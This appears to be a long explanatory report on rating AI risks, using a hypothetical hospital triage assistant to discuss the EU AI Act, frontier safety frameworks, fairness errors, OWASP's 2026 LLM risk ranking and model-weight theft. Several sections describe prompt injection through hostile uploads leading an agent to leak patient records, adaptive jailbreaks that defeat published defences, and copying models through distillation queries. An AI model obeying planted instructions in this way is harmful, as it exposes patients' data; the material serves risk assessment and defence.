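The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists four classes of risk under the AI Act. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk, such as most uses of AI to detect employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements. Users of systems such as chatbots must be told that they are dealing with AI. The Act places no obligations on the rest. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last class.

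Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight sensitive areas that includes emergency patient triage. Classifying by purpose is quick, and a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class by estimating that harm is unlikely. But two triage systems get the same class even if one makes ten times as many mistakes.

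The list is based on criteria much like those of the United Nations. *Article 7*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets out what the Commission must consider before adding a use. The criteria include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether it would fall disproportionately on one group, and whether people can opt out. The Commission must also consider how easily the outcome could be reversed, and may never treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Unlike the United Nations criteria, these also include the likely benefits.

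In 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a supplier breaks these bans if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards don't reliably prevent it. The second test requires evidence of what the system does in practice, so whether a system is banned can depend partly on how likely it is to produce this material.

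Once a system is classed as high-risk, probability explicitly counts again. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, so excellent protection of patient records couldn't offset an unacceptable risk of telling emergency patients to wait.

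Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, but it gives no scale and no figure for what is acceptable. For example, a hospital might decide that the assistant must under-rate fewer than 1% of urgent cases in every language group before it goes live.

*Article 27* adds an assessment of fundamental rights by certain organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies and private providers of public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare as an example of such a service. Before first use, the organisation must describe:

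- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation then reports the results to the authorities. It doesn't have to score anything.

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If the hospital were in the EU, its triage assistant would be an Annex III system, so the earlier date would apply. Because the hospital also sells the service, it would probably have a provider's duties under Article 9 as well as a user's under Article 27.

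Organisations can easily stop putting grave harms first once they have classified their systems under the Act. Guidance on ics.ie, the Irish Computer Society's website, suggests sorting systems into the Act's classes and then, as one option, multiplying severity by probability, each rated from 1 to 3. A harm with the highest severity and lowest probability would score 3 (3×1), below a harm rated 2 on both, which would score 4 (2×2).

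### Thresholds set by capability

Companies that develop the most capable models worry about catastrophes with no precedent, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. They set capability thresholds instead of estimating how often this would happen. A company names an outcome it must prevent, works out which abilities a model would need to bring it about, and tests its models for them. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, and some companies commit to halting development if they can't provide them.

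*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the policies of 12 companies. One of Meta's scenarios is a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. OpenAI has a threshold for a model that speeds up AI research enough for a generation's worth of improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Both companies decide which risks to include based partly on whether the harm would be severe, and instantaneous or irremediable, which is close to the United Nations' criteria.

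The researchers scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18% and the highest was 34%. No company published severity or probability scores for its risk models (accounts of how a harm could happen), and none stated the risk it would tolerate as probability multiplied by severity. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of some harms in words. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but didn't seem to apply it to particular scenarios.

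Some of these low marks reflect a disagreement about method, since a company that puts severity first may see no need to multiply it by likelihood. But the companies do rely on likelihood. Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, required safeguards that made it "highly unlikely" that users could consistently get dangerous help from a model. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether that means one chance in 20 or one in 20,000.

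Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies let them judge their safeguards relative to competitors'. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. This departs from severity-first thinking, because the catastrophe would be just as grave. The researchers assessed only the commitments in the companies' policies, so actual practice may be better or worse. Anthropic replaced the policy they examined with a new version in February 2026.

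### Rating fairness by who bears the harm

Expected loss adds everyone's losses together, so it doesn't show who suffers them. Suppose the hospital's assistant handles 20,000 patients a year, one visit each, and a tenth of them write in a second language. The table compares the assistant's 90 yearly fairness errors with the same number spread evenly over all patients.

| | Errors spread evenly | All errors on one tenth of patients |
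|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Rate for second-language patients | 0.45% | 4.5% |
| Rate for other patients | 0.45% | 0% |
| Expected loss a year | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |

The second-language patients face ten times the risk they would under an even spread, yet the overall error rate and expected loss are the same. The risk also adds up for people who need care often. If errors were independent between visits, a second-language patient who came five times would have a 21% chance of at least one error, compared with 2% under an even spread. The Council of Europe uses the term "level of exposure" for the proportion of a group that a system harms, and gives the example of poorer people, who may be highly exposed to errors by a model that allocates public benefits.

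To rate fairness, assessors therefore need each group's error rate among the patients whom errors could harm most. Placing a patient too low in the queue is dangerous mainly for those who need care soon. If 600 of the 2,000 second-language patients need care soon, and all 90 errors fall on them, the assistant under-rates 15% of those 600. Assessors should also count these errors separately from false alarms, because two groups could have equal overall accuracy even if the errors mostly made one group wait too long and mostly let the other see a nurse sooner than necessary.

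Testers can't tell what caused a gap between groups from the gap alone, since the groups' members may differ in age or illness. They can look for the cause by changing one detail in otherwise identical records, as the UT Southwestern researchers did with emergency patients' records. For the triage assistant, they could translate the same description of symptoms into several languages and compare the urgency ratings.

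The same error can also hurt some people more than others. A patient who struggles with the language may find it harder to phone to say the pain is getting worse, so an extra hour's wait could be more dangerous for them. The Council of Europe tells assessors to consider such differences when they judge scale, and the United Nations asks companies to consider vulnerability when they set priorities.

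Measuring group error rates requires knowing who belongs to which group, which can mean handling sensitive data. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows organisations to process such data, including ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

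### Can six kinds of harm share one scale?

An organisation with many AI systems may want a single rating for each, covering all six kinds of harm. Suppose system A scores 5 for safety and 1 for everything else, while system B scores 2 for all six. How the organisation combines these scores determines which system gets attention first.

| Method | System A: 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | System B: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | First |
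|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.7 | 2.0 | B |
| Weighted average, with 30% on safety and 14% on each of the others | 2.2 | 2.0 | A |
| Worst score | 5 | 2 | A |
| Separate lists | Higher for safety | Higher for the other five | Depends on the list |

Averaging the six ratings can put a system that could kill someone behind one with only minor problems. Suppose system A is rated 5 out of 5 for safety and 1 for everything else, while system B is rated 2 for everything. A averages about 1.7 and B averages 2, so B comes first. This order also depends on arbitrary labels. If the organisation numbered its five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, A would average 3.5 and B would still average 2, so A would come first.

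Giving safety more weight can correct the order. In this example, A overtakes B once safety has more than 25% of the total weight. But enough lesser problems can still outweigh a grave one. If safety has 30% of the weight, a system that scores 1 for safety and 3 for everything else gets 2.4, ahead of A.

Taking the worst score comes closest to the United Nations' position, because a good score elsewhere can't offset a bad one. It also gives the same order however the levels are numbered, as long as a higher level always has a higher number. But it ignores all the other scores, so A ties with a system that scores 5 on all six. The organisation could break such ties by comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst, and so on.

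Even this method assumes that a 5 means the same thing for every kind of harm. On the hospital's matrix, the $12 million loss from model theft gets a 5 for impact, while telling an emergency patient to wait gets a 4. Taking the worst impact would rank the hospital's lost income above a patient's life. The team would have to redefine the levels, perhaps by reserving the top one for death and other irreparable harm to people.

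Separate lists avoid the need for a common scale. Clinicians can rank the safety risks, security staff can rank the leaks, and each list can have its own limit on what is acceptable. The AI Act similarly requires each hazard's remaining risk to be acceptable. But if all the lists share one budget, someone must still decide whether the next $100,000 goes to safety or to confidentiality. It seems sensible to keep harms to people on separate lists with firm limits, and to compare the organisation's own losses in money.

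### Putting a money value on injury

Money would work as a common scale if people could agree on a price for injury. Economists often derive one from what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If 100,000 patients would each pay $80 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death. That figure is the price of a small reduction in risk for many people, and it doesn't mean that any of them would accept $8 million to die.

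Poorer people can pay less, so this method would put a lower value on their lives if it used each group's own figure. A single figure for everyone avoids that but still doesn't show who bears the risk. Under the United Nations' rule on remedies, no sum counts as restoring someone who has died.

Some AI companies define severe harm by both casualties and economic damage. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the human and economic harms in each definition are equally bad, xAI's implies $10 million per death and OpenAI's implies roughly $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. This tenfold gap could change which of two risks ranks first, though neither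 company presented its definition as a price for a life or had to defend the implied figure.

The hospital's figures contain a similar judgement. The hospital puts the cost of a safety failure at $8 million and of a fairness failure at $30,000, so one emergency patient told to wait counts as much as 267 second-language patients placed too low in the queue.

### If every grave harm comes first

Critics reply that a severity-first rule can leave assessors without a ranking. Because one criterion is enough to make a harm severe, the hospital could reasonably rate two-thirds of its list as severe, namely safety, integrity, confidentiality and fairness.

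The United Nations treats severity as relative, so a company should compare its harms with each other and work down from the worst. The hospital can use likelihood to break ties. Safety and integrity failures can both cause death, but safety failures happen ten times as often, so safety comes first and integrity second. If fairness and confidentiality form the next group, fairness comes before confidentiality. This order still places a rare but deadly event above frequent, less serious ones.

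Taken literally, however, the rule leads to absurd results, such as putting a fatal failure expected once in a million years ahead of certain injury to thousands of people. Most assessors would therefore ignore harms below some minimum likelihood, as the Council of Europe in effect permits. But choosing that minimum means deciding how much probability should count, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

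The rule also gives little guidance when every option carries a risk of death. Turning off the triage assistant would prevent its mistakes, but it would also lead to some deaths if the assistant catches critical illnesses that nurses miss. The hospital would have to compare the expected number of deaths with and without it. The United Nations' ban on offsetting doesn't settle that choice, because the benefit and the harm are of the same kind.

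Another objection is that refusing to state weights only hides them. Suppose the hospital rejects a safeguard that would cost $2 million and prevent 0.2 safety failures a year. If it believes those figures and has the money, it has in effect valued preventing one failure at less than $10 million. A manager who says life has no price can still make that decision, and patients can't see the value it implies.

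The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required "any" remaining risk to be acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticises this as unworkable and recommends letting providers consider what is reasonable and weigh costs against benefits. The final Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but it doesn't mention weighing costs against benefits.

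*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act using a rule from safety engineering, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, this means reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. The hospital could apply the rule by choosing a multiplier, say three, and paying up to three times the value of the harm a safeguard prevents. Preventing 0.2 safety failures a year is worth $1.6 million at $8 million each, so the hospital would pay up to $4.8 million and would have to buy the $2 million safeguard. The multiplier favours safety over savings, as the severity-first view requires, and anyone can see and dispute it.

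## How well can the likelihood of an AI failure or attack be known?

The rule of paying up to three times the value of the harm prevented works only if the hospital knows how many failures a safeguard prevents. If the $2 million safeguard prevents 0.2 safety failures a year, the hospital has to buy it. If it prevents only 0.05, the benefit is worth $400,000, and the hospital can refuse to buy it because it costs more than three times that amount, or $1.2 million.

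Other rating methods also need a likelihood. A matrix uses a likelihood level, an expected loss calculation uses a rate, and AIVSS includes a threat multiplier. People who put the gravest harms first still use likelihood to choose between two potentially fatal harms. How well anyone can know the likelihood depends largely on whether an attacker is involved.

### Failures without an attacker

The hospital can measure how often the triage assistant makes mistakes by taking a random sample of past cases, asking nurses to judge each one without seeing the assistant's answer, and counting the cases the assistant placed too low. In the example, the assistant gets 90 of 2,000 second-language visits a year wrong, or 4.5%. A sample of 400 such visits would contain about 18 errors, from which the hospital would estimate a true rate between 3% and 7%.

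Rare failures are harder to measure by sampling. The assistant wrongly tells an emergency patient to wait once in 40,000 visits, so a sample of 400 would almost certainly contain no examples. Testers can instead write many emergency cases, measure how often the assistant fails on them, and multiply that rate by the number of real emergencies a year to estimate the yearly number of failures.

The measured error rate also depends on the nurses' judgement. If two nurses disagree about 5% of cases, an apparent error rate of 4.5% may mostly reflect differences between nurses. The rate can change when the supplier updates the model or a flu season brings in different patients. But patients don't change how they describe chest pain to get round the hospital's latest fix, so last month's error rate is usually a fair guide to next month's.

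### Attackers respond to defences

A new defence can change both how often attackers try and how often they succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

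The likelihood of a successful attack also depends on how many times the attacker tries. In the chatbot test by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 15% of attacks still worked after the repairs. If each new attempt had an independent 15% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can reuse any prompt that works.

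Security specialists don't expect a complete fix for prompt injection soon. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" in June. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explained to ReversingLabs, another security company, that database programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives its instructions and data as one text. Each safeguard can therefore lower an attack's chance of success but not bring it to zero.

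A hospital can't learn much from its own years without a leak either. If patient records leaked an average of 0.2 times a year, it would have a 55% chance of seeing no leaks in three years. Even at one leak a year, the chance would be 5%. Three years without a leak are therefore compatible with any rate from almost zero to about one a year, which covers several likelihood levels in the hospital's risk matrix. The record would also be out of date as soon as somebody published an easier attack.

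### OWASP's test of votes against incidents

Most likelihood ratings for attacks rest on expert judgement because measurement is so hard. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (OWASP, 2026), published in August 2026, lists the most critical security risks for applications built on large language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for this one OWASP also used incident records and compared the two.

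The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers to read them. Of the records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. A vote by hundreds of practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and the incidents counted for one-quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years there had been enough data to influence the decisions.

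The project leaders kept the incidents' share low so that one noisy year couldn't override the practitioners' vote. They considered a share of one quarter enough to move a risk by a tier where the vote and the incident records differed widely. The table gives the new order, as listed by SC Media, with the comparisons that OWASP or commentators on its document have reported.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote compared with incidents |
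|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (too many tools, permissions or powers) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Not reported |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Not reported |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Rise due to the vote |
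| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Not reported |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Not reported |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Not reported |

Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that teams fight these attacks hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". On this view, the low count reflects organisations' spending on defence, so they would be wrong to treat it as a reason to cut that spending.

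The weighting also affects the ranking. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). If sensitive information disclosure came second on both lists, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP presumably combined another kind of score, in which case prompt injection stayed first because its lead in the vote was large enough.

The defence effect is plausible and has familiar parallels, such as the low number of measles cases in a vaccinated population. But practitioners could use the same argument to excuse any vote, because they can always credit their defences when something they fear seldom happens. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them, which would suggest more successful attacks. Both statements can be true if safeguards around the models stop most of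 the damage, but the incident count doesn't establish that they do.

The low count of prompt injections has other possible explanations. Prompt injection is a technique, while many of the other entries describe an outcome. If hidden instructions make an agent email patient records to a stranger, whoever records the incident may file it as a disclosure of sensitive information. Victims may also see the leak without finding the document that caused it. OWASP's classifiers also left 1,075 records unsorted, more than each of the ten categories would hold if the sorted records were divided evenly. If many of those vague reports were prompt injections, that alone would make the count too low.

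By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the records. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list, yet misinformation rose only two places. OWASP uses the term for incorrect or misleading output credible enough to influence a person's decision or an agent's action. This includes an assistant confidently telling an emergency patient to wait, so a hospital that copied the practitioners' order would probably test too late for the failure with its largest expected loss.

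Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests that practitioners think mostly about attackers and overlook failures that involve no attacker. That seems right, since the voters work in security. Mend.io, which sells AI security tools, also says these failures are the most expensive, but a count of incidents doesn't measure what each one cost.

Excessive agency is a better case for combining the two kinds of evidence. It ranks high in both the practitioner vote and the incident records, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the two agree most clearly here. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because practitioners read about the same incidents that end up in the databases. Still, checking the vote against the records could have exposed a large error about agents.

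The list helps little with two of the hospital's six risks. It has no entry for unfair treatment. It groups copying a model through queries with floods of costly requests, under unbounded consumption, so that entry's rank doesn't show how likely model theft is by itself.

### What incident databases miss and over-count

A harm enters a public database only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved and makes it public. Suppose outsiders hear about half of the hospital's outages but only one in 1,000 of its fairness failures. A database would then gain three outages from the hospital every year and one fairness failure about every 11 years, even though the expected loss from fairness failures is more than ten times that from outages.

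Databases can also contain entries that don't record real incidents. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public collection separate from OWASP's, has more than 7,000 entries. They include real breaches, but also published software flaws, attacks that researchers demonstrated, findings by red teams, and one entry for each probe in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning language models. The entries that don't record real incidents are useful for listing threats, but an assessor who counted them as attacks would overstate the likelihood of the threats that researchers prefer to study.

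The collection leaves out fairness and bias harms that have no security element. When it merges duplicate reports, it keeps the highest severity rating any of them gave. Both choices are reasonable for a security catalogue, but they make the collection unsuitable for comparing the six kinds of harm.

The mix of sources can also change a ranking. A vulnerability database supplies many software flaws, whereas a database of harms supplies more cases in which a model was simply wrong. If OWASP had used a different mix, misinformation might have ranked quite differently, even if models misled people just as often.

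Incident databases also rarely record how many systems were in use, how many people used them, or what safeguards they had, so their counts usually cannot be turned into rates. A hundred incidents would be alarming among 1,000 hospitals using an assistant, but not among a million. A rising count can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more organisations use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

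### Do raters agree with each other?

An assessor who can't check a rating against events can compare it with a colleague's, but the two may differ. Wunder and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, a system for rating the severity of ordinary software flaws. The respondents answered some of its questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings from before.

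Likelihood is probably harder to rate consistently than severity, because assessors also have to imagine who might attack and why. Most participants knew about the problems with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) but still found it useful. That is reasonable if they use the score to start a discussion, but less so if a contract requires repairs for everything that scores above 7.0.

Language models can now produce ratings much more cheaply than people. In the SaferAI comparison on ransomware, simulated experts came close to human experts on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. A team could probably challenge its own ratings with a model. Treating five answers from the same model as five separate opinions would be riskier, because the model would have the same blind spots each time.

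When a team measures agreement, it should allow for luck. Two assessors who rate most risks as 3 will often agree even if neither has thought about them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two assessors agree on 60% of risks and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. High agreement doesn't make the ratings correct. The practitioners who voted on OWASP's list mostly rated misinformation as a low risk, and the incident records suggest they were wrong.

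### Predicting attacks on ordinary software

Likelihood estimates for ordinary software can rely much less on opinion. FIRST publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a listed flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model makes the estimates from facts such as the type of flaw, the supplier, and whether anyone has published attack code. Sensors on many networks record which flaws attackers try to exploit, so FIRST can check the predictions and improve the model.

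FIRST compared EPSS with CVSS using about 139,000 flaws and a month of attacks in October 2023.

| Rule for choosing repairs | Share of all flaws repaired | Share of repaired flaws that were attacked | Share of attacked flaws that were repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65% | 63% |

Under the EPSS rule, an organisation would have done about a twentieth of the work and still fixed most of the flaws that attackers used. But it would have missed more than a third of those flaws, so an organisation with more staff might choose a lower threshold. The comparison shows that a high CVSS severity score is weak evidence of a coming attack.

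An EPSS score is the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw somewhere within 30 days. The hospital may not be among their targets, so even this score isn't the hospital's own likelihood of attack. An assessor also can't copy it into a column of yearly chances, because a steady 10% chance every 30 days amounts to a 72% chance over a year.

Nobody has built an equivalent for most AI flaws. EPSS depends on each flaw having a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A flaw in an AI software library can get a CVE number, but a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions does not fit the list, because it appears in thousands of services with different tools and safeguards rather than in one version of one product. Attacks that exploit this tendency are also harder to detect automatically, because a hostile document can consist of ordinary sentences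 and may work only when combined with other material the model has read.

The hospital can still use EPSS for the ordinary parts of its system, such as the server that stores the model's weights, but it has to estimate the likelihood of the upload and guideline attacks.

### From benchmark results to probabilities

Tying expert judgement to something measurable is one way to improve such estimates. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and other SaferAI researchers gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, and had them estimate probabilities. The researchers found the method promising but in need of improvement.

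The experts are needed because a benchmark score doesn't measure the probability of harm. In a hacking exercise, a model has a clear goal and no defender trying to stop it, whereas a real attacker has to pick a target, get access, avoid detection and profit from the result. The organiser therefore has to define one step of the attack and one type of attacker, then ask the experts how likely that attacker is to succeed at that step if a model can solve exercises of a certain difficulty.

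The estimated likelihood also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a hostile upload makes the assistant leak patient records at 2%, 5% and 20%. The average is 9%. Many forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives the highest answer less influence here and produces an estimate of about 6%. With four hostile uploads a year and a loss of $5 million per leak, the expected annual loss is $1.8 million by the first method and $1.2 million by the second. The organiser should choose the method before seeing the answers.

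Experts also differ in skill. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which risk analysts have used in fields such as nuclear safety, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. It is hard to find enough good test questions about attacks on AI, because so few attacks have a well-documented rate. Once models can solve nearly every exercise in the benchmarks, experts can no longer tell from a new model's score whether it is more dangerous than the last one.

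### How quickly ratings go stale

A sound likelihood rating can soon become wrong. Google's security unit Mandiant found that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw after a patch was released fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. This trend began before AI agents could do much of the work of exploiting flaws. OWASP expects AI tools to make attackers faster, which is one reason AIVSS has a high default threat multiplier.

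Suppose the hospital reviews its ratings every three months. A new attack published at a random time would wait an average of about six weeks for the next review. If attackers began using it five days after publication, the old rating would usually stay in place for weeks after the attacks began. It makes more sense to review a rating after an event such as a new published attack or a change of model, and to keep the quarterly meeting for risks that change slowly.

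Eight of the ten entries in OWASP's list moved between the 2025 and 2026 editions, partly because of the new method. Security engineer Advait Patel, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that improper output handling fell to last place because the other risks became more urgent, not because it became safer. A rank can therefore become outdated even if the likelihood of the risk hasn't changed.

The OWASP project leaders advise designers to rely less on the likelihood that a model will resist an attack, assume that somebody will eventually fool it, and limit what it can then do. For the triage assistant, this means setting the chance of a successful injection to 100% and working out how many records one upload could expose. If the hospital limits the exposure to one patient's record instead of the whole database, it reduces the risk without having to know how skilled the attackers are.

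Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees in principle but fears that companies will respond by adding more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves differently on every run, so nobody can approve all its behaviour in advance, and that it would be better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. A hospital will probably want both access limits, which cap the loss from a leak, and fast detection, which gives assessors the data they lack about how often leaks happen.

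### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful data would come from many organisations that count the same things. If 100 hospitals used similar assistants and each had 0.2 leaks of patient records a year, they would together expect 20 leaks in one year. A count of 20 would put the rate for each hospital between about 0.12 and 0.31 leaks a year, which is narrow enough to use in an expected-loss calculation. One hospital would need a century to record as many leaks, which is too long for the estimate to be useful.

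The hospitals would have to record the number of uploads, the safeguards in place, and blocked attempts as well as leaks. These records would also test OWASP's claim about the effect of defences. If OWASP is right, all the hospitals should see many attempts, and those with weak safeguards should have most of the leaks. If even the poorly defended hospitals see few attempts, practitioners have probably overrated prompt injection, at least for hospitals. Researchers would have to allow for hospitals buying better safeguards because attackers already target them.

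The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will supply some data on attacks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, and send a fuller report after 72 hours. But Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…* that the Act governs products, not how an organisation deploys an agent. If a hospital gave its AI assistant too much access, a serious leak might never appear in those reports. Mistakes that involve no attacker would also be missing.

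Raters could settle part of the argument by writing down probabilities and checking them later. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A rater who gives a leak a 20% chance scores 0.04 if there is no leak and 0.64 if there is one, and a lower average is better. A single forecast proves almost nothing, but a few hundred across many hospitals would show whether raters can tell which hospitals are likely to have a leak. If they did no better than someone who gave every hospital the average rate, the hospitals could use the average and spend the time on tests.

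## How much harm does model theft do?

Assessors who agreed on the likelihood of model theft could still rate its risk very differently, because they disagree about the loss. Microsoft's 2021 matrix gives copying through queries a low impact. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research institute RAND planned for states that might spend up to $1 billion on stealing a leading model's weights.

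These assessors are partly rating different events. An exact copy of the weights is worth more than an imitation, and a leading laboratory has more to lose than a firm with a small classifier. They also count different victims. Microsoft describes impact as the effects on the organisation, so its matrix leaves out people a thief harms by using the copy.

### How a model gets out

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief can then run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Without breaking in, a thief can still make an imitation of the model by collecting its answers to queries and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

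| Route | What the thief gets | What makes it more likely | What makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to storage or servers | The exact weights | Many stored copies, a well-funded attacker | Few copies, encryption, alarms on large transfers |
| Insider | The exact weights | Many staff who can read the files | Narrow access, approval by two people, logs |
| Supplier or early customer | The exact weights | Copies on other companies' machines | Contracts, inspections, a hidden mark in each copy |
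| Queries | An imitation | Open sign-up, cheap and detailed answers | Query limits, identity checks, detection of unusual use |

Some leaks of model weights are publicly known. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither leak required a skilled break-in. The accusations US laboratories made in 2026 mostly concern copying models through queries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such operation and says the operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

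For the triage assistant, the likelihood of copying depends largely on the query limits. Suppose a partner clinic needs 100,000 answers to train a good imitation. At 1,000 queries a day it would finish in a little over three months, but at 100 a day it would need almost three years, by which time the model would be out of date. To protect the model, a limit only has to make copying take longer than the model's commercial lead lasts. The limit must still allow enough queries for the clinic's real patients, and it works less well if several clinics pool their answers.

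### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted attackers by their resources. An organisation at each of their five security levels could probably stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

| Level | Strongest attacker it would probably stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for a few days | $1,000 |
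| 2 | A professional working for a few weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading cyber power | $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | $1 billion |

In 2024 the researchers thought no company could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. Their advice for the lower levels included keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people read them, and hardening the programs staff use to work with them.

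The levels grade an owner's defences, not the loss from a theft, so the owner still has to decide which attackers would want the model and what they would do with it. The hospital would probably aim for level 2 or 3, because its model is more likely to attract competitors and criminals than spies. If it rents its base model from a supplier that keeps the weights, much of the work of protecting them falls to the supplier.

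### What the loss contains, and who bears it

The losses from model theft fall on several different parties, and an owner's accounts show only some of them.

| Consequence | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Customers leave for a cheaper copy | The owner |
| The rival avoids the cost of training its own model | Nobody directly, as this is the thief's gain |
| Attackers practise on the copy before attacking the original | The owner and its users |
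| Somebody uses a copy without safeguards to cause harm | Mostly outsiders |
| The copy makes mistakes that the original would not | The copy's users and those it gives advice about |

When a rival steals a model, the owner loses future sales. Assessors often add the training cost that the rival avoids, but this counts much of the loss twice. The owner has already spent that money and still has the model. The avoided cost is better evidence of how likely theft is, because it is the amount a rival could save by copying.

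Copying a model through distillation can save a company a lot of money. A September 2026 advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on distillation by Chinese companies says that the training cost of $5.6 million published by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data taken from US models.

Attackers who practise on a stolen copy of a model can make other risks on the list worse. Suppose the copy helps them refine their hidden instructions, and leaks of patient records double from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. At $5 million a leak, that adds $1 million to the expected cost of the theft for each year the higher rate lasts. A team that rates theft and leaks separately will miss this link unless somebody writes it down.

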